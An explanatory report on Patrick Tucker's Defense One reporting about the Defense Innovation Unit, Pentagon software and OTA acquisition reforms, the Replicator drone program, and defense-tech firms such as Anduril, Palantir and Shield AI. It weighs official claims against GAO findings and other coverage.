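# Patrick Tucker's reporting on the Defense Innovation Unit and defense-tech startups

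## Who is Patrick Tucker, and what is the Defense Innovation Unit?

Patrick Tucker is an American journalist and the science and technology editor of Defense One, an online trade publication about the US military. Much of his recent work covers how the Department of Defense (which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys software, drones and artificial intelligence from companies outside the traditional arms industry. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), created in 2015, is the Pentagon office that brings such commercial technology into the military. It has had four heads since the summer of 2025.

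Three of the best-known new suppliers began on venture capital. Anduril sells drones, missiles and surveillance towers, along with Lattice, the software that links them. Palantir sells software that combines an organization's scattered data, which the military uses for intelligence, logistics and, under the AI program Project Maven, finding targets. Shield AI sells its own drone, the V-BAT, and Hivemind, software that can fly an aircraft without a pilot, GPS or a radio link.

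### Tucker and Defense One

Tucker came to the subject from futurism. He was deputy editor of The Futurist for nine years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Patrick Tucker*, and handled communications for the magazine's nonprofit publisher, the World Future Society, according to GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Patrick Tucker*. In his 2014 book The Naked Future, he argues that phones, sensors and social media produce so much data about each person that predicting what individuals will do, from falling ill to committing a crime, is becoming inexpensive and routine. He doubts that the old kind of privacy can come back, and he wants people to use their data for their own purposes instead of leaving all the predicting to companies and governments.

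At Defense One, Tucker has written about DIU's order for software to run drone swarms, Anduril's takeover of an Army headset program, and several rounds of purchasing reform. These articles also appear under his name in a second archive, Washington Technology's *Patrick Tucker*. Colleagues including Lauren C. Williams and Thomas Novelly cover the same subjects, so a Defense One article on DIU is not necessarily Tucker's.

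Defense One started in 2013 and belongs to GovExec, which calls itself an "intelligence and engagement platform for companies serving the public sector". GovExec sells contractors information about upcoming government purchases and ways to reach the officials who make them. GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023) reported that the site gets well over a million page views a month, largely from defense and national security leaders. The figure is GovExec's own, and the text ends by offering companies "brand elevation" in front of those readers. GovExec also runs events, and its *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team to Better Cover the Future* (2023) announced that Tucker would lead Genius Machines, a quarterly series for 2024 on AI in military operations.

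The companies Tucker writes about are also his readers and his employer's potential customers. Much of the trade press makes its money this way, which is a reason to check who is quoted in an article, but not to distrust it.

### Why a startup struggles to sell to the Pentagon

The military buys most of its major equipment through programs of record. Each program has its own continuing line in the budget and an approved requirement, a document that specifies what the equipment must do. Officials write the requirement years before delivery. Funding follows a separate schedule. An armed service settles its plan for a fiscal year more than a year before that year begins, and Congress then has to vote the funds. These delays are manageable for a submarine, but software may be out of date before the first payment.

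When the Army opened a new drone program, it generally gave mass production to one or two large incumbents, a former official explained in Defense One's *DIU leader exits, leaving behind a blueprint for faster tech* (2025), so even investors willing to take risks had little reason to fund a newcomer. Most of these incumbents are prime contractors, or "primes", established firms such as Lockheed Martin that hold the main contract for a system.

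Research money can pay for a prototype's trial, but if no budget line exists for buying the product afterwards, the company has no customer, even if the prototype works and its user is satisfied. People in the field call this gap the valley of death. Doug Beck, who ran DIU from 2023 to 2025, conceded in CNAS's *DIU 3.0* (2024) that the unit's past prototypes "were rarely adopted with the scale and integration necessary" to affect the most important war plans. He was asking for a bigger role for DIU at the time, but this is still an unusual admission for a director to make about his own office.

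### One drone company, two routes

Imagine a firm of thirty engineers whose software lets one soldier direct a dozen small drones. The Army likes it.

On the ordinary route, an Army office first writes a requirement for drone-control software and gets it approved. The Army then requests money in a later budget and waits for Congress. Next, a program office publishes a request for proposals under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for contracts. If the contract repays the developer's costs instead of setting a fixed price, the bidder needs an accounting system that the government considers adequate for tracking each contract's costs, which a firm of thirty engineers may not have. The software needs an Authority to Operate, the security approval for running on a military network. Classified work requires a facility clearance, which a company can get only if a government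 office or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. Most likely, a prime contractor wins the contract and takes the startup on as a subcontractor, or the startup runs out of money while the requirement is still in draft.

An Army unit or a combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations, for instance in the Indo-Pacific) explains what it cannot do, and DIU publishes a short description of the problem without prescribing a solution. The problem might be how one operator can control many drones when radios are jammed. This kind of solicitation is called a Commercial Solutions Opening, or CSO. Companies reply with a brief paper or a set of slides. DIU and the Army invite the most promising firms to pitch, ask one or more of them for a full proposal, and negotiate price, milestones and rights in the software.

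The resulting agreement rests on Other Transaction Authority (OTA), a legal power to make deals outside the standard procurement rules, mainly for prototypes and the production that follows them. OTA dates to 1958 and was created for NASA. Kirchhoff (2023), one of DIU's leaders at the time, recounts in *A Requiem for Defense Innovation?* how the unit built the CSO on this authority in 2016. The law generally requires either that a "nontraditional" contractor or a small business take a significant part in the work, or that the private side pay at least a third of the cost.

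The legal definition of a "nontraditional" company is broader than the word suggests. Beck (2025), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, told a House subcommittee that it covers any company that has gone at least a year without a defense contract or subcontract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards, which are detailed bookkeeping rules that exempt small businesses. A company of any size can qualify, even if it has worked for the military before. By Beck's count, over 91% of DIU's vendors were nontraditional, but only about a third were new to the Pentagon.

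In fiscal 2024 DIU posted 27 solicitations, received 2,436 proposals and awarded 81 prototype contracts worth $403.8 million. That is about ninety proposals per solicitation, one award for every thirty proposals, and about $5 million per award. These ratios are rough because some of the awards may have come from the previous year's solicitations. Kirchhoff writes that a CSO agreement could close in under a month. The contracts Beck showcases, for software to coordinate autonomous systems, took five months from concept to award, which is still very fast compared with a program of record.

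Once the prototype works, the officials in charge sign a success memo, and the Army can give the company a production contract without holding a new competition, provided the original selection was competitive. The two sides still have to settle quantities and price, and the contract needs funding, so Kirchhoff's claim that conversion needs no further negotiation is too strong.

If the trial ends in January 2027, the Army will already have finished its plan for fiscal 2028, so the first budget that could include a new line is for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. If each engineer costs $250,000 a year, the firm would spend about $13 million on staff during those twenty-one months. An average DIU award would cover eight of those months. The Army can move money from something else in the meantime, but Congress must approve larger shifts.

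DIU has sometimes bridged the gap itself. In fiscal 2024 it put $15 million into small drones for company-level Army units. Beck testified that the project went from idea to initial fielding in six months, compared with two to five years under Middle Tier Acquisition, an existing fast-track process for major purchases. The Army still had to find money in later budgets to buy more.

Beck also reported a cumulative transition rate of 56%. DIU counts a transition when a successful prototype leads to a production or service contract of any size with a government body. Beck had counted 52 transitions by early 2024, and DIU added 13 in fiscal 2024, for a total of at most 65 through the end of that fiscal year. DIU had made 531 prototype awards by May 2025. These figures need not conflict with the 56% rate, because several awards can belong to one project and DIU presumably leaves out prototypes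 still under way. But the rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a founder who signs a prototype agreement will get a production contract.

### From DIUx to DIU

Ash Carter, defense secretary under President Obama, announced the unit in April 2015 as DIUx, the "x" standing for "experimental". He had been making the case for it since 2001, when he wrote that commercial companies would come to develop most of the technology armies need. The first DIUx had an office at Moffett Field in Silicon Valley. It could not award contracts quickly on its own, so its role was to connect companies with military buyers.

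Thirteen months later, in May 2016, Carter relaunched the unit. According to Defense One's *Pentagon Shakes Up Silicon Valley Outreach*, he replaced the founding director, George Duchak, with a team led by Raj Shah, a former F-16 pilot who had founded a cybersecurity company. He also announced a second office in Boston and had the unit report directly to him. Carter's own account, Belfer Center's *What’s Next for DoD’s First Start-Up*, also mentions a request for $30 million in new funding and a reserve unit led by Doug Beck, a Navy Reserve commander who worked at Apple.

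Defense One covered the doubters at length. It quoted Congress's complaint, in the then-pending defense authorization bill for 2017, that outreach was going ahead "without sufficient attention being paid to breaking down the barriers" that kept nontraditional contractors away. The bill cited lengthy contracting and the failure to transition technologies. Defense officials conceded part of this, and one told reporters that the process was "not going to be perfect".

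Other reporting from those weeks supports the doubters. Breaking Defense's *SecDef Carter Unveils DIUX 2.0; Cans Current Leadership* reported senior officials' claim that DIUx had helped execute 20 technology acquisitions, but Syeed (2016), in *The Pentagon Reboots Its Silicon Valley Outpost*, found that only three of 20 projects had reached a contract in the first eight months. Carter wrote of a "funding pipeline" for nearly two dozen projects, which fits Syeed's count better than the officials' claim. Breaking Defense's reporter also heard the armed services' deputy information chiefs discuss DIUx, and the Army's would say only that the potential was there.

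The CSO, which followed within months, dealt with the first half of Congress's complaint. Kirchhoff says the relaunched unit's pilot projects came to $250 million in eighteen months, and that purchases through the CSO across the whole Pentagon had reached $39 billion by 2022. His favorite case is an app for planning aircraft refueling in the air war against ISIS. DIUx produced it in 132 days for $1.5 million, after a ten-year, $750 million program of record had failed to deliver one. The comparison somewhat overstates DIUx's advantage, since the larger program was supposed to modernize entire air operations centers. Still, the Air Force liked the app enough to build a software organization, Kessel Run, around the approach.

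Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Biden, said in 2022 that anyone who heard a good story about a DIU project should "ask them when it's going into production", and in what numbers and at what unit cost. Kirchhoff quotes this as evidence of a closed mind. But it is also the second half of Congress's complaint, and DIU's leaders have since largely come to agree. West (2026), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, told a House subcommittee as DIU's director that "rapid contracting alone is insufficient", because companies still get stuck on network approvals, classified facilities and access to testing. Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*, reported that in September 2026 DIU announced a trial contract model to speed up security clearances for startups.

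The unit's place in the Pentagon hierarchy has changed more than once. In August 2018 the Pentagon dropped the "x" and made DIU permanent. After Carter left, DIU stopped reporting directly to the secretary and came under the under secretary for research and engineering. According to Kirchhoff, Michael Griffin, who held that office at the time, was somewhat scornful of Silicon Valley. Secretary Lloyd Austin restored the direct reporting line in April 2023 and brought in Beck, who focused the unit on the needs of the combatant commands and helped run Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

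Beck resigned in August 2025, on a Friday according to Defense One and on the following Monday according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon CTO to oversee Defense Innovation Unit following Beck’s exit* (2025). Defense One's sources attributed the resignation to political pressure, and its article cited a Reuters report that officials had objected to his donations to Democrats. His methods remained in place after he left. Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the whole department, in March 2025, to make DIU's way of contracting the default for software.

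Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, became acting director. He said DIU would stay independent and keep reporting to the secretary (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon tech chief says DIU will continue to report to SECDEF*). In January 2026 Hegseth made DIU a Field Activity, a more permanent legal form, and named Owen West as director. West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who had led the cost-cutting DOGE team at the Pentagon, took over in March. He cut the unit's seven technology portfolios to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs" (networks that connect sensors to weapons).

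West did not stay long either. On October 2, 2026, he went on leave from DIU to run a new Pentagon office for unmanned systems, and his deputy, Travis Metz, became acting director. Metz is a former venture capital investor who had led the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap drones. He reports directly to Hegseth, according to an unnamed official cited in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026). But the January reorganization placed DIU in a group of innovation offices led by Michael, the chief technology officer, according to DIU's *Defense Innovation Unit Announces New Director, Designation as Defense Field Activity* (2026), and West testified in May that the unit follows Michael's strategic direction.

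## Can the Pentagon buy software and AI the way companies do?

A company that needs software usually compares products that already exist and buys one. The Pentagon has more often written a long specification and paid a contractor to build to it. Doug Beck argued against this practice in December 2024, while he was still running DIU. The Pentagon, he said at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual conference in California, should give companies "a consistent demand signal of the critical areas we'll be buying in", such as AI, autonomy, space and biotechnology, and let them work out what to make. Tucker reported the argument in Defense One's *Are AI defense firms about to eat the Pentagon?*

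Beck hoped that this would make companies compete. It would also make them pay for development before they have a customer. Tucker noted that the approach could suit Anduril, which builds and even battle-tests products before the Pentagon asks for them. It would be harder for a firm of thirty engineers, because a list of priority areas doesn't provide money for payroll. Several leading AI suppliers had also just announced partnerships with one another, and Tucker thought it unclear how these would fit with Beck's hope for competition.

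Two months later, an anonymous senior defense official described a similar bargain to Tucker for Defense One's *Pentagon may break up tech offices in acquisition-policy shift* (2025). The official said that the Pentagon used to pay $100 million for research leading to a prototype, but would now pay "a couple million dollars" and industry would pay the other $98 million. The official also described a plan to combine parts of DIU, the Strategic Capabilities Office and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) into a single buying office. It would spend the money of the armed services' program executive offices, which manage the services' major purchases. A former official objected that those offices do not decide how to spend money, but carry out programs that Congress has funded and senior officers have defined.

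Tucker's source called the plan very much open to change, and it did change. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and DIU both came under Emil Michael in August 2025, but the January 2026 reorganization left DIU and the Strategic Capabilities Office as separate offices, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The source had also told Tucker that the administration would invest in "autonomous killer robots" rather than "artificial intelligence", a term the source claimed not to understand. Six months later, the CDAO's *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025) described a department that wanted to become "AI-first".

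### The memo of March 6, 2025

Hegseth's first big move on software was a memo on how offices should manage software programs and ask companies for offers, and what kind of agreement they should sign. Tucker covered it in an article that Washington Technology also ran, as *Pentagon aims to accelerate acquisition of new tech through software-contracting change*.

Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for managing software programs. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 had ordered the Pentagon to create it. A program on the pathway does not count as a major defense acquisition program and can skip the slow joint process for approving requirements. The program office plans briefly, then builds in rounds, with users trying each version. Within a year of first committing money, it must show that the software works in actual operations. Hegseth also made DIU's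 usual tools, the CSO and the OTA, the defaults for requesting proposals and making agreements.

None of these tools was new. About 82 programs were already using the pathway, an official said in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth signs memo pushing forward Software Acquisition Pathway expansion*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 2023 that adoption was slow, partly because contracting officers did not know how to apply the pathway to existing programs and worried about breaking rules. Hegseth gave his acquisition office 30 days to write an implementation plan and barred the rest of the department from adding restrictions that the law does not require.

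The order covers the software inside weapons as well as business systems. When Tucker asked how it would affect a program like the F-35 fighter, an official said the change applies to programs in the planning phase or at a "natural transition point" where it makes sense to switch. The exception is sensible because changing contracts midway can cost more than it saves, but it also gives managers of older programs a defensible reason not to switch.

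The rules for contracts above $100 million are a little looser than Tucker reported. He wrote that all of them need approval from the under secretary for acquisition. According to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements* (2025), the acquisition chief of the Army, Navy or Air Force can instead approve a CSO contract of that size, and the Pentagon must notify Congress within 45 days of the award. For a prototype OTA above $100 million, a senior official must certify in writing that the project is essential to critical national security objectives. Above $500 million, Congress must be notified 30 days in advance.

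OTAs can exceed these thresholds with approval. The Army's OTA with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets was originally worth up to $21.9 billion. Tucker's remark that OTAs do not suit massive platforms such as ballistic missile submarines also needs qualifying. *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* (Liang, 2025) reported that the Pentagon used an OTA in May 2025 to seek prototypes of a nuclear-capable, sea-launched cruise missile.

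The people who had to carry out the order were nervous. Steve Morani, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, said that his phone was "blowing up" and that there was a lot of angst at first, according to Albon's *In the wake of Hegseth’s software memo, experts eye further change*. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, said this was because three sentences from a user now had to replace 3,000 pages of requirements. But officials were also learning. An Air Force analyst told Albon that an app for teaching CSOs had gone from around 200 users at a time to almost 3,000.

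### What DIU's figures leave out

Officials pointed to DIU as proof that the method works. Tucker reported their count of more than 500 OTAs since 2016, with 88% going to nontraditional contractors and 68% to small businesses. These percentages are shares of the number of awards, so they don't show how much money each group received or how many prototypes the military went on to buy.

GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), published a week before the memo, contains much of the missing information. From fiscal 2016 through 2023, DIU made 450 prototype awards worth about $1.7 billion, an average of just under $4 million each. More than 90% of that money came from the services and other partners rather than DIU's own budget. Sixty-two of the agreements, about one in seven, had led to production, though some of the others were still under way. The resulting production deals had a combined spending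 ceiling of over $5.5 billion, but actual orders can come to far less.

DIU's own transition rate was 51% in GAO's report, and Beck later put it at 56%. The rate covers projects with at least one finished prototype, and a project can apparently count as a success even if most of the companies in it got nothing further. In a project for small underwater drones, two companies finished their prototypes in 2019. The Navy gave one of them a production contract four years later, in 2023, and the other was still waiting when GAO checked.

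Speed is the main selling point of the DIU method, but GAO's findings on it are mixed. DIU aimed to make an award within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal. GAO found that it missed this target 85% of the time and took about 172 days on average. Tucker cited the 110 days DIU needed to sign Anduril for drone software as an example of fast contracting. That seems fair compared with the usual process, but 110 days is not typical of DIU.

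GAO's larger complaint was that DIU could not tell whether it was succeeding. More than a year after Beck redirected the unit toward the military's most critical needs, it had no measurable goals for that work. DIU accepted all six of GAO's recommendations and reported in May 2025 that it was forming a group to set targets. In August 2026, GAO still listed all six as open.

### The expert who called it a big deal

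Near the top of his March article, Tucker wrote that "one expert" considered the memo a "big deal", because it would push the Pentagon to stop building its own software and buy what is on the market. Further down he named her as Tara Murphy Dougherty, chief executive of Govini, which he described as a "data and decision science company". Govini sells software to the Pentagon, which Tucker did not mention. She is the only outside expert he quoted, and the only other people in the article are Hegseth and unnamed officials.

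Murphy Dougherty also told Tucker that Advana, the Pentagon's in-house data analysis tool, would be one of the first tests of the new policy. Govini's product, Ark, analyzes supply chains, production and logistics, so the company would have a better market if the Pentagon stopped building data tools.

Her argument has other support. A law from the Clinton years requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before it builds its own, and Palantir won a lawsuit against the Army over this requirement. A commission of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded in March 2025 that the Pentagon too often develops software that it could buy. Albon also quoted a vendor who liked the memo, an executive at Applied Intuition, but alongside named officials who described the difficulties. Tucker should have included half a sentence on Govini's business.

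The choice between buying and building has since become less simple. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that new Pentagon guidance on the practice took effect on September 8, 2026. If a small staff team can write a usable tool with AI, buying a license is not always cheaper, at least for simple jobs.

### From executive order to November reforms

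President Trump signed an executive order on defense buying on April 9, 2025. It set a "general preference" for OTAs well beyond software, gave Hegseth 60 days to produce a reform plan, and called for a review of major programs. Tucker and Jennifer Hlad covered the order in Defense One's *Long-sought goal of better Pentagon buying may finally be within reach* (2025). They were unusually hopeful, writing in their own voice that after decades of failed attempts, this was "just maybe" the one with the best chance.

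Part of their evidence was a Navy office, PEO Digital, which was testing AI to screen proposals for things like classified information and conflicts of interest. An unnamed official there said a year of one person's work was becoming a process that takes about 30 seconds. Tucker and Hlad called the office a model for the rest of the department, but gave no figure for its savings and no outside assessment. Murphy Dougherty appears several times in this article too, and it ends with her approval of the order. Govini lists the article on its news page, crediting Tucker but not Hlad.

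Mike Brown, a former head of DIU, makes the best objection to the article's optimism in the article itself. He told Defense One that requirements, contracting and budgeting form one system, and that contracting reform achieves little if the other two stay as they are. He said a budget takes three years and congressional staff manage it through some 1,700 separate lines. Jerry McGinn, a contracting expert at George Mason University, found the order "light on details" about production after the prototype. Both criticisms concern the valley of death, and DIU officials also told GAO that long-term funding was an obstacle.

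Murphy Dougherty complained in April that testing was "sclerotic", with too many steps. The Pentagon has since reduced its oversight of testing. In July, Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that, according to GAO, staff cuts had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive.

In November 2025 Tucker, Lauren C. Williams and Thomas Novelly obtained a six-page draft of Hegseth's plans to change requirements and budgets, and described it in Defense One's *Experts see promise, risk in Pentagon’s draft acquisition reforms* (2025). New "portfolio acquisition executives" would each run a group of related programs and shift money among them. Contractors would earn more for delivering early and less for delivering late, many purchases would have two suppliers, and offices would use OTAs much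 more.

The three reporters quoted a wider range of people than Tucker had in March. Eric Fanning, who heads the main aerospace trade association, was enthusiastic. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, warned that penalties for lateness may lead companies to deliver poor products on time. A former military official was angry about useless American drones piled up in Ukrainian warehouses. Like Beck, he wanted the Pentagon to send clearer demand signals, but he meant money that arrives when expected. He said no executive wants to hire hundreds of people and then lay them off because Congress has not passed a budget.

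The version Hegseth issued on November 7 was weaker than the leaked draft. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official now at AEI, compared the two texts and found that the final one dropped the preference for OTAs and the direct line of authority from program managers through the portfolio executives to each service's acquisition chief. Service comptrollers kept a say in moving money. The headline of his opinion piece, *The sabotage of Secretary Hegseth's acquisition reform initiative*, is stronger than his evidence, because he suspected the bureaucracy but conceded that the leaked draft may simply have been an old one.

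Much of the plan survived. The portfolio executives exist, and Congress has backed the change. Hegseth also abolished the joint requirements process that many people blamed for the valley of death. The rule on two suppliers applies only "where affordable and appropriate", and officials can waive it. Under the accompanying strategy, offices decide when using OTAs is "in the best interest of the warfighter and the taxpayer". The March default for software still applies.

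Spending data show little sign of a rush to the new methods. GovWin, which sells market research to contractors, counted 2,069 OTA awards and modifications in the first full quarter after the March memo, against 1,979 a year earlier. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) said the directive appeared "stillborn". It found even less spending through CSOs, and none by the Navy that quarter, though these figures probably miss CSOs that led to OTAs.

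The full-year numbers are somewhat better. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon awarded 2,797 OTAs for information technology, a category that includes drones and satellite communications, according to GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026). That was 8% more than the year before, but the number had grown by about 22% in fiscal 2024 without any order from Hegseth. His memo came almost halfway through fiscal 2025, so it could still have an effect later.

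### Less oversight, more favoritism?

In March, Tucker covered the main objection to OTAs in two sentences. He wrote that they reduce congressional oversight because a traditional solicitation gives lawmakers more time to review a program, but that Congress created the authority and has pushed the Pentagon to use it more.

The reply is historically accurate. Congress first let the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, use OTAs in 1989, later extended them to the whole department and, in the defense act for fiscal 2016, to production. But this history doesn't show that Congress can see what it is getting. Pressure for OTAs also came from outside Congress. Palantir's Shyam Sankar and former Google chief Eric Schmidt both promoted them in testimony to Congress, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts.

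The lack of information about OTAs matters more than the time for review. The annual list of OTAs that the Pentagon sends to Congress is not public. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype OTAs in fiscal 2024 but did not know how many of its prototypes led to production, because it does not track the ordinary contracts that follow. It also lacks good totals for how much of the work nontraditional companies do. Half the prototype money from fiscal 2021 through 2024 went through consortia, which are groups of companies with a manager that distributes the work. Microsoft and AstraZeneca were the only nontraditional companies among the ten largest recipients of OTA money in those years.

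Frank Kendall, who was the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Obama and encouraged OTAs in some cases, told the Bulletin that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals, though he did not name a corrupt one. DIU's competitions look fairly open. One space communications project drew 132 proposals, and nine companies had agreements by late 2023. The danger is greater at the production stage, where the winner of the prototype faces no new competitor and the government may have little information about its costs. The Pentagon says market competition will keep prices down, but that is hard to apply when there is only one supplier. Its program offices seem to see the problem. Of 18 weapon programs GAO examined, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly, officials said, to get better insight into costs.

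A company that loses an ordinary competition can protest the award, but the law is unsettled on whether it can protest an OTA. In February 2025 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the court could hear Raytheon's challenge to an OTA for a missile interceptor, but the ruling does not bind the court's other judges.

Julia Gledhill of the Stimson Center, a think tank, wants Congress to narrow the authority. In *The Pentagon Has Gone Too Far In Using Other Transaction Authority (OTA)*, an opinion piece for Breaking Defense, Gledhill (2026) warned of "a generation of Pentagon boondoggles". The line above her article calls OTAs the "predominant approach to military contracting", which is an exaggeration because the $18 billion spent through them in fiscal 2024 was about 2% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. Congress has instead been leaning toward broadening it, and in late 2025 both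 the House and Senate versions of the defense bill contained provisions to let traditional contractors take a larger part in OTAs.

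## What has he reported about Anduril, Palantir and Shield AI?

In one week in December 2024, Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI, OpenAI, Oracle and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton announced partnerships on defense work. Tucker wrote in Defense One that this might be the start of an era in which software firms take over the old contractors' influence. The headline, *Are AI defense firms about to eat the Pentagon?*, plays on the investment analyst Byron Callan's prediction that software was "going to eat the military too".

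The most important deal joined Palantir and Anduril, whose products partly overlap. Palantir brought its data platforms and held the contract for Project Maven. Anduril brought Lattice, a mesh network in which devices pass data to one another instead of sending it all through a central hub. A day earlier, Palantir had expanded a partnership with Shield AI in which the roles were more clearly divided. Shield AI's software flies the aircraft, and Palantir's turns the data they collect into a picture for commanders. Oracle offered Anduril cloud computing close to the battlefield, and Booz Allen agreed to make logistics and autonomy tools with Palantir.

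Shield AI and Anduril compete in piloting and swarm software, so Palantir now had ties to both rivals. Alliances like these made Tucker doubt Beck's hope for competition. An unnamed defense official told him they could be "a play to shape the next administration's approach" to buying technology. Anduril and Palantir did not answer Tucker's questions, so the motive remains one official's guess. Tucker reported no agreement to stop bidding against each other, and the military generally wants its suppliers' products to exchange data. His closing remark that the executives are "hunting together" goes further than his evidence.

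### How big are the three firms?

Tucker reported that Palantir had passed Lockheed Martin in market value in November 2024. But market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and the three firms' sales were still small by Pentagon standards. Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, reported revenue of $1 billion for Anduril in 2024 and about $300 million for Shield AI in 2025, short of its $400 million target. Shield AI's chief executive, Gary Steele, suspected that more than half of the company's business that year was outside the United States.

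Palantir took in just under $2.9 billion from businesses and governments in 2024. Even if all the revenue of Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI had come from the Pentagon, it would have been less than half a percent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. That figure leaves out SpaceX and many smaller venture-backed companies.

These companies may also grow without displacing the large contractors. The Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of military spending, argues in *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* that Congress will find it hard to cut older weapons because they bring profits to large contractors and jobs to lawmakers' districts. It expects the government to enlarge the budget and pay for both old and new weapons. Replicator is so far the best test of whether the Pentagon would buy the new kind of weapon in quantity and on time.

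### Replicator's promise

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. Under the plan, the military would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems across air, land, sea and other domains within 18 to 24 months, chiefly to deter China. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them.

Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman have since published an insider account, *Move Fast and Scale*. They explain that for Replicator, Hicks's team picked drones the armed services were already developing and tried to get them into production sooner, without creating a new office or program of record. Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a service each confirm in turn that a weapon meets an approved need, and a memo can spend weeks moving between them. For Replicator, officials settled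 the question together on one secure call. DIU coordinated the work.

The cost was about $1 billion over two years. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late, so the Pentagon had to take some of the money from older accounts. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, and deliveries began in May 2024. The Pentagon named only a few of the systems, including AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, which circles an area before diving on a target, and two Anduril drones, the Ghost X and the Altius-600.

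### Software for a thousand drones

In Ukraine, one soldier usually flies one drone. An army that wants to use thousands of drones at once cannot spare thousands of pilots, so it needs software that lets one person direct a group of them.

Suppose an operator wants twenty drones from four manufacturers to search a stretch of coast. The software divides the coast into sectors and assigns each drone one that suits its position, battery and sensors. It translates the order into commands that each maker's autopilot accepts. The drones share what they detect. If one crashes, the others split its sector among themselves without waiting for the operator. If jamming cuts the radio link, each drone has to continue on its own until the link returns.

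In November 2024 DIU chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to build prototypes of software that could coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of machines, Tucker reported in Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms*. DIU signed Anduril for this work in 110 days. The software competition drew 165 proposals from 132 companies, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU picks 7 companies to support Replicator autonomy, C2 efforts*. Another 119 companies competed to supply communications that would survive jamming, and four won. DIU did not disclose what any of the contracts were worth.

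Tucker's article listed several trials as evidence that Lattice works, all taken from Anduril's statement and rightly attributed to the company. In a Navy exercise, operators used it to connect more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds. In an Army test, one soldier managed several aircraft that found and destroyed a surface-to-air missile site. Tucker did not point out that a dozen is far fewer than a thousand. DIU's deputy director, Aditi Kumar, was more cautious, telling a Defense One event that the drones might need hardware changes before they could run the software and that DIU had little time to test the combination.

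### Did Replicator miss its goal?

Replicator's two years ended in August 2025, as a speaker at Brookings (2025) noted that month. In January 2026, Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reported that the program had missed its August delivery goal. The article did not give the number of drones delivered.

Hicks and Sherman insist that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025. On whether it met the goal by August, they write, "We cannot say for sure". They have an interest in the answer, but to their credit they cite the most damaging figure, a public statement by a former military official at DIU that by June 2025 "hundreds" of systems had reached the troops and thousands more were on contract. To get from hundreds to several thousand by the end of August, the Pentagon would have had to deliver more drones in about ten weeks than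 in the whole previous year, so Defense One's verdict is very likely right.

The money was not necessarily wasted. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" fielding thousands of systems, and Congress added $500 million that July for what appears to be the same purpose. In December the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific said the effort was "very much alive". The Pentagon may well have passed the original target since then, but outsiders cannot check because it has kept much of the program classified. Even several thousand systems would be few compared with the more than one million drones that Ukraine's government sent to front-line units in a year.

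By September 2025 the Pentagon had moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The Wall Street Journal gave delays as one reason for the move, according to Hicks and Sherman. Defense One called the new group "essentially a re-branding".

### The Orchestrator challenge

On January 13, 2026, DIU, the DAWG and the Navy offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a mixed fleet. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who led the DAWG, wanted troops to state the effect they want, along with its timing and limits, in plain language instead of "clicking through menus". Companies had twelve days to apply. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) sets out a series of increasingly difficult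 sprints for the selected companies. Any company that failed a sprint would be eliminated, and the successful ones would move straight to follow-on contracts.

The task is close to the one DIU gave Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero fourteen months earlier, with more emphasis on the human side. The Pentagon's decision to hold a second competition on this scale suggests that none of the three had yet delivered a general solution.

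SpaceX and xAI entered a six-month contest, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. Ten months after the launch, it still had no announced winner. On November 19, 2026, the Pentagon said that the program had "advanced" and promised to publish the results once it was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). It named no companies.

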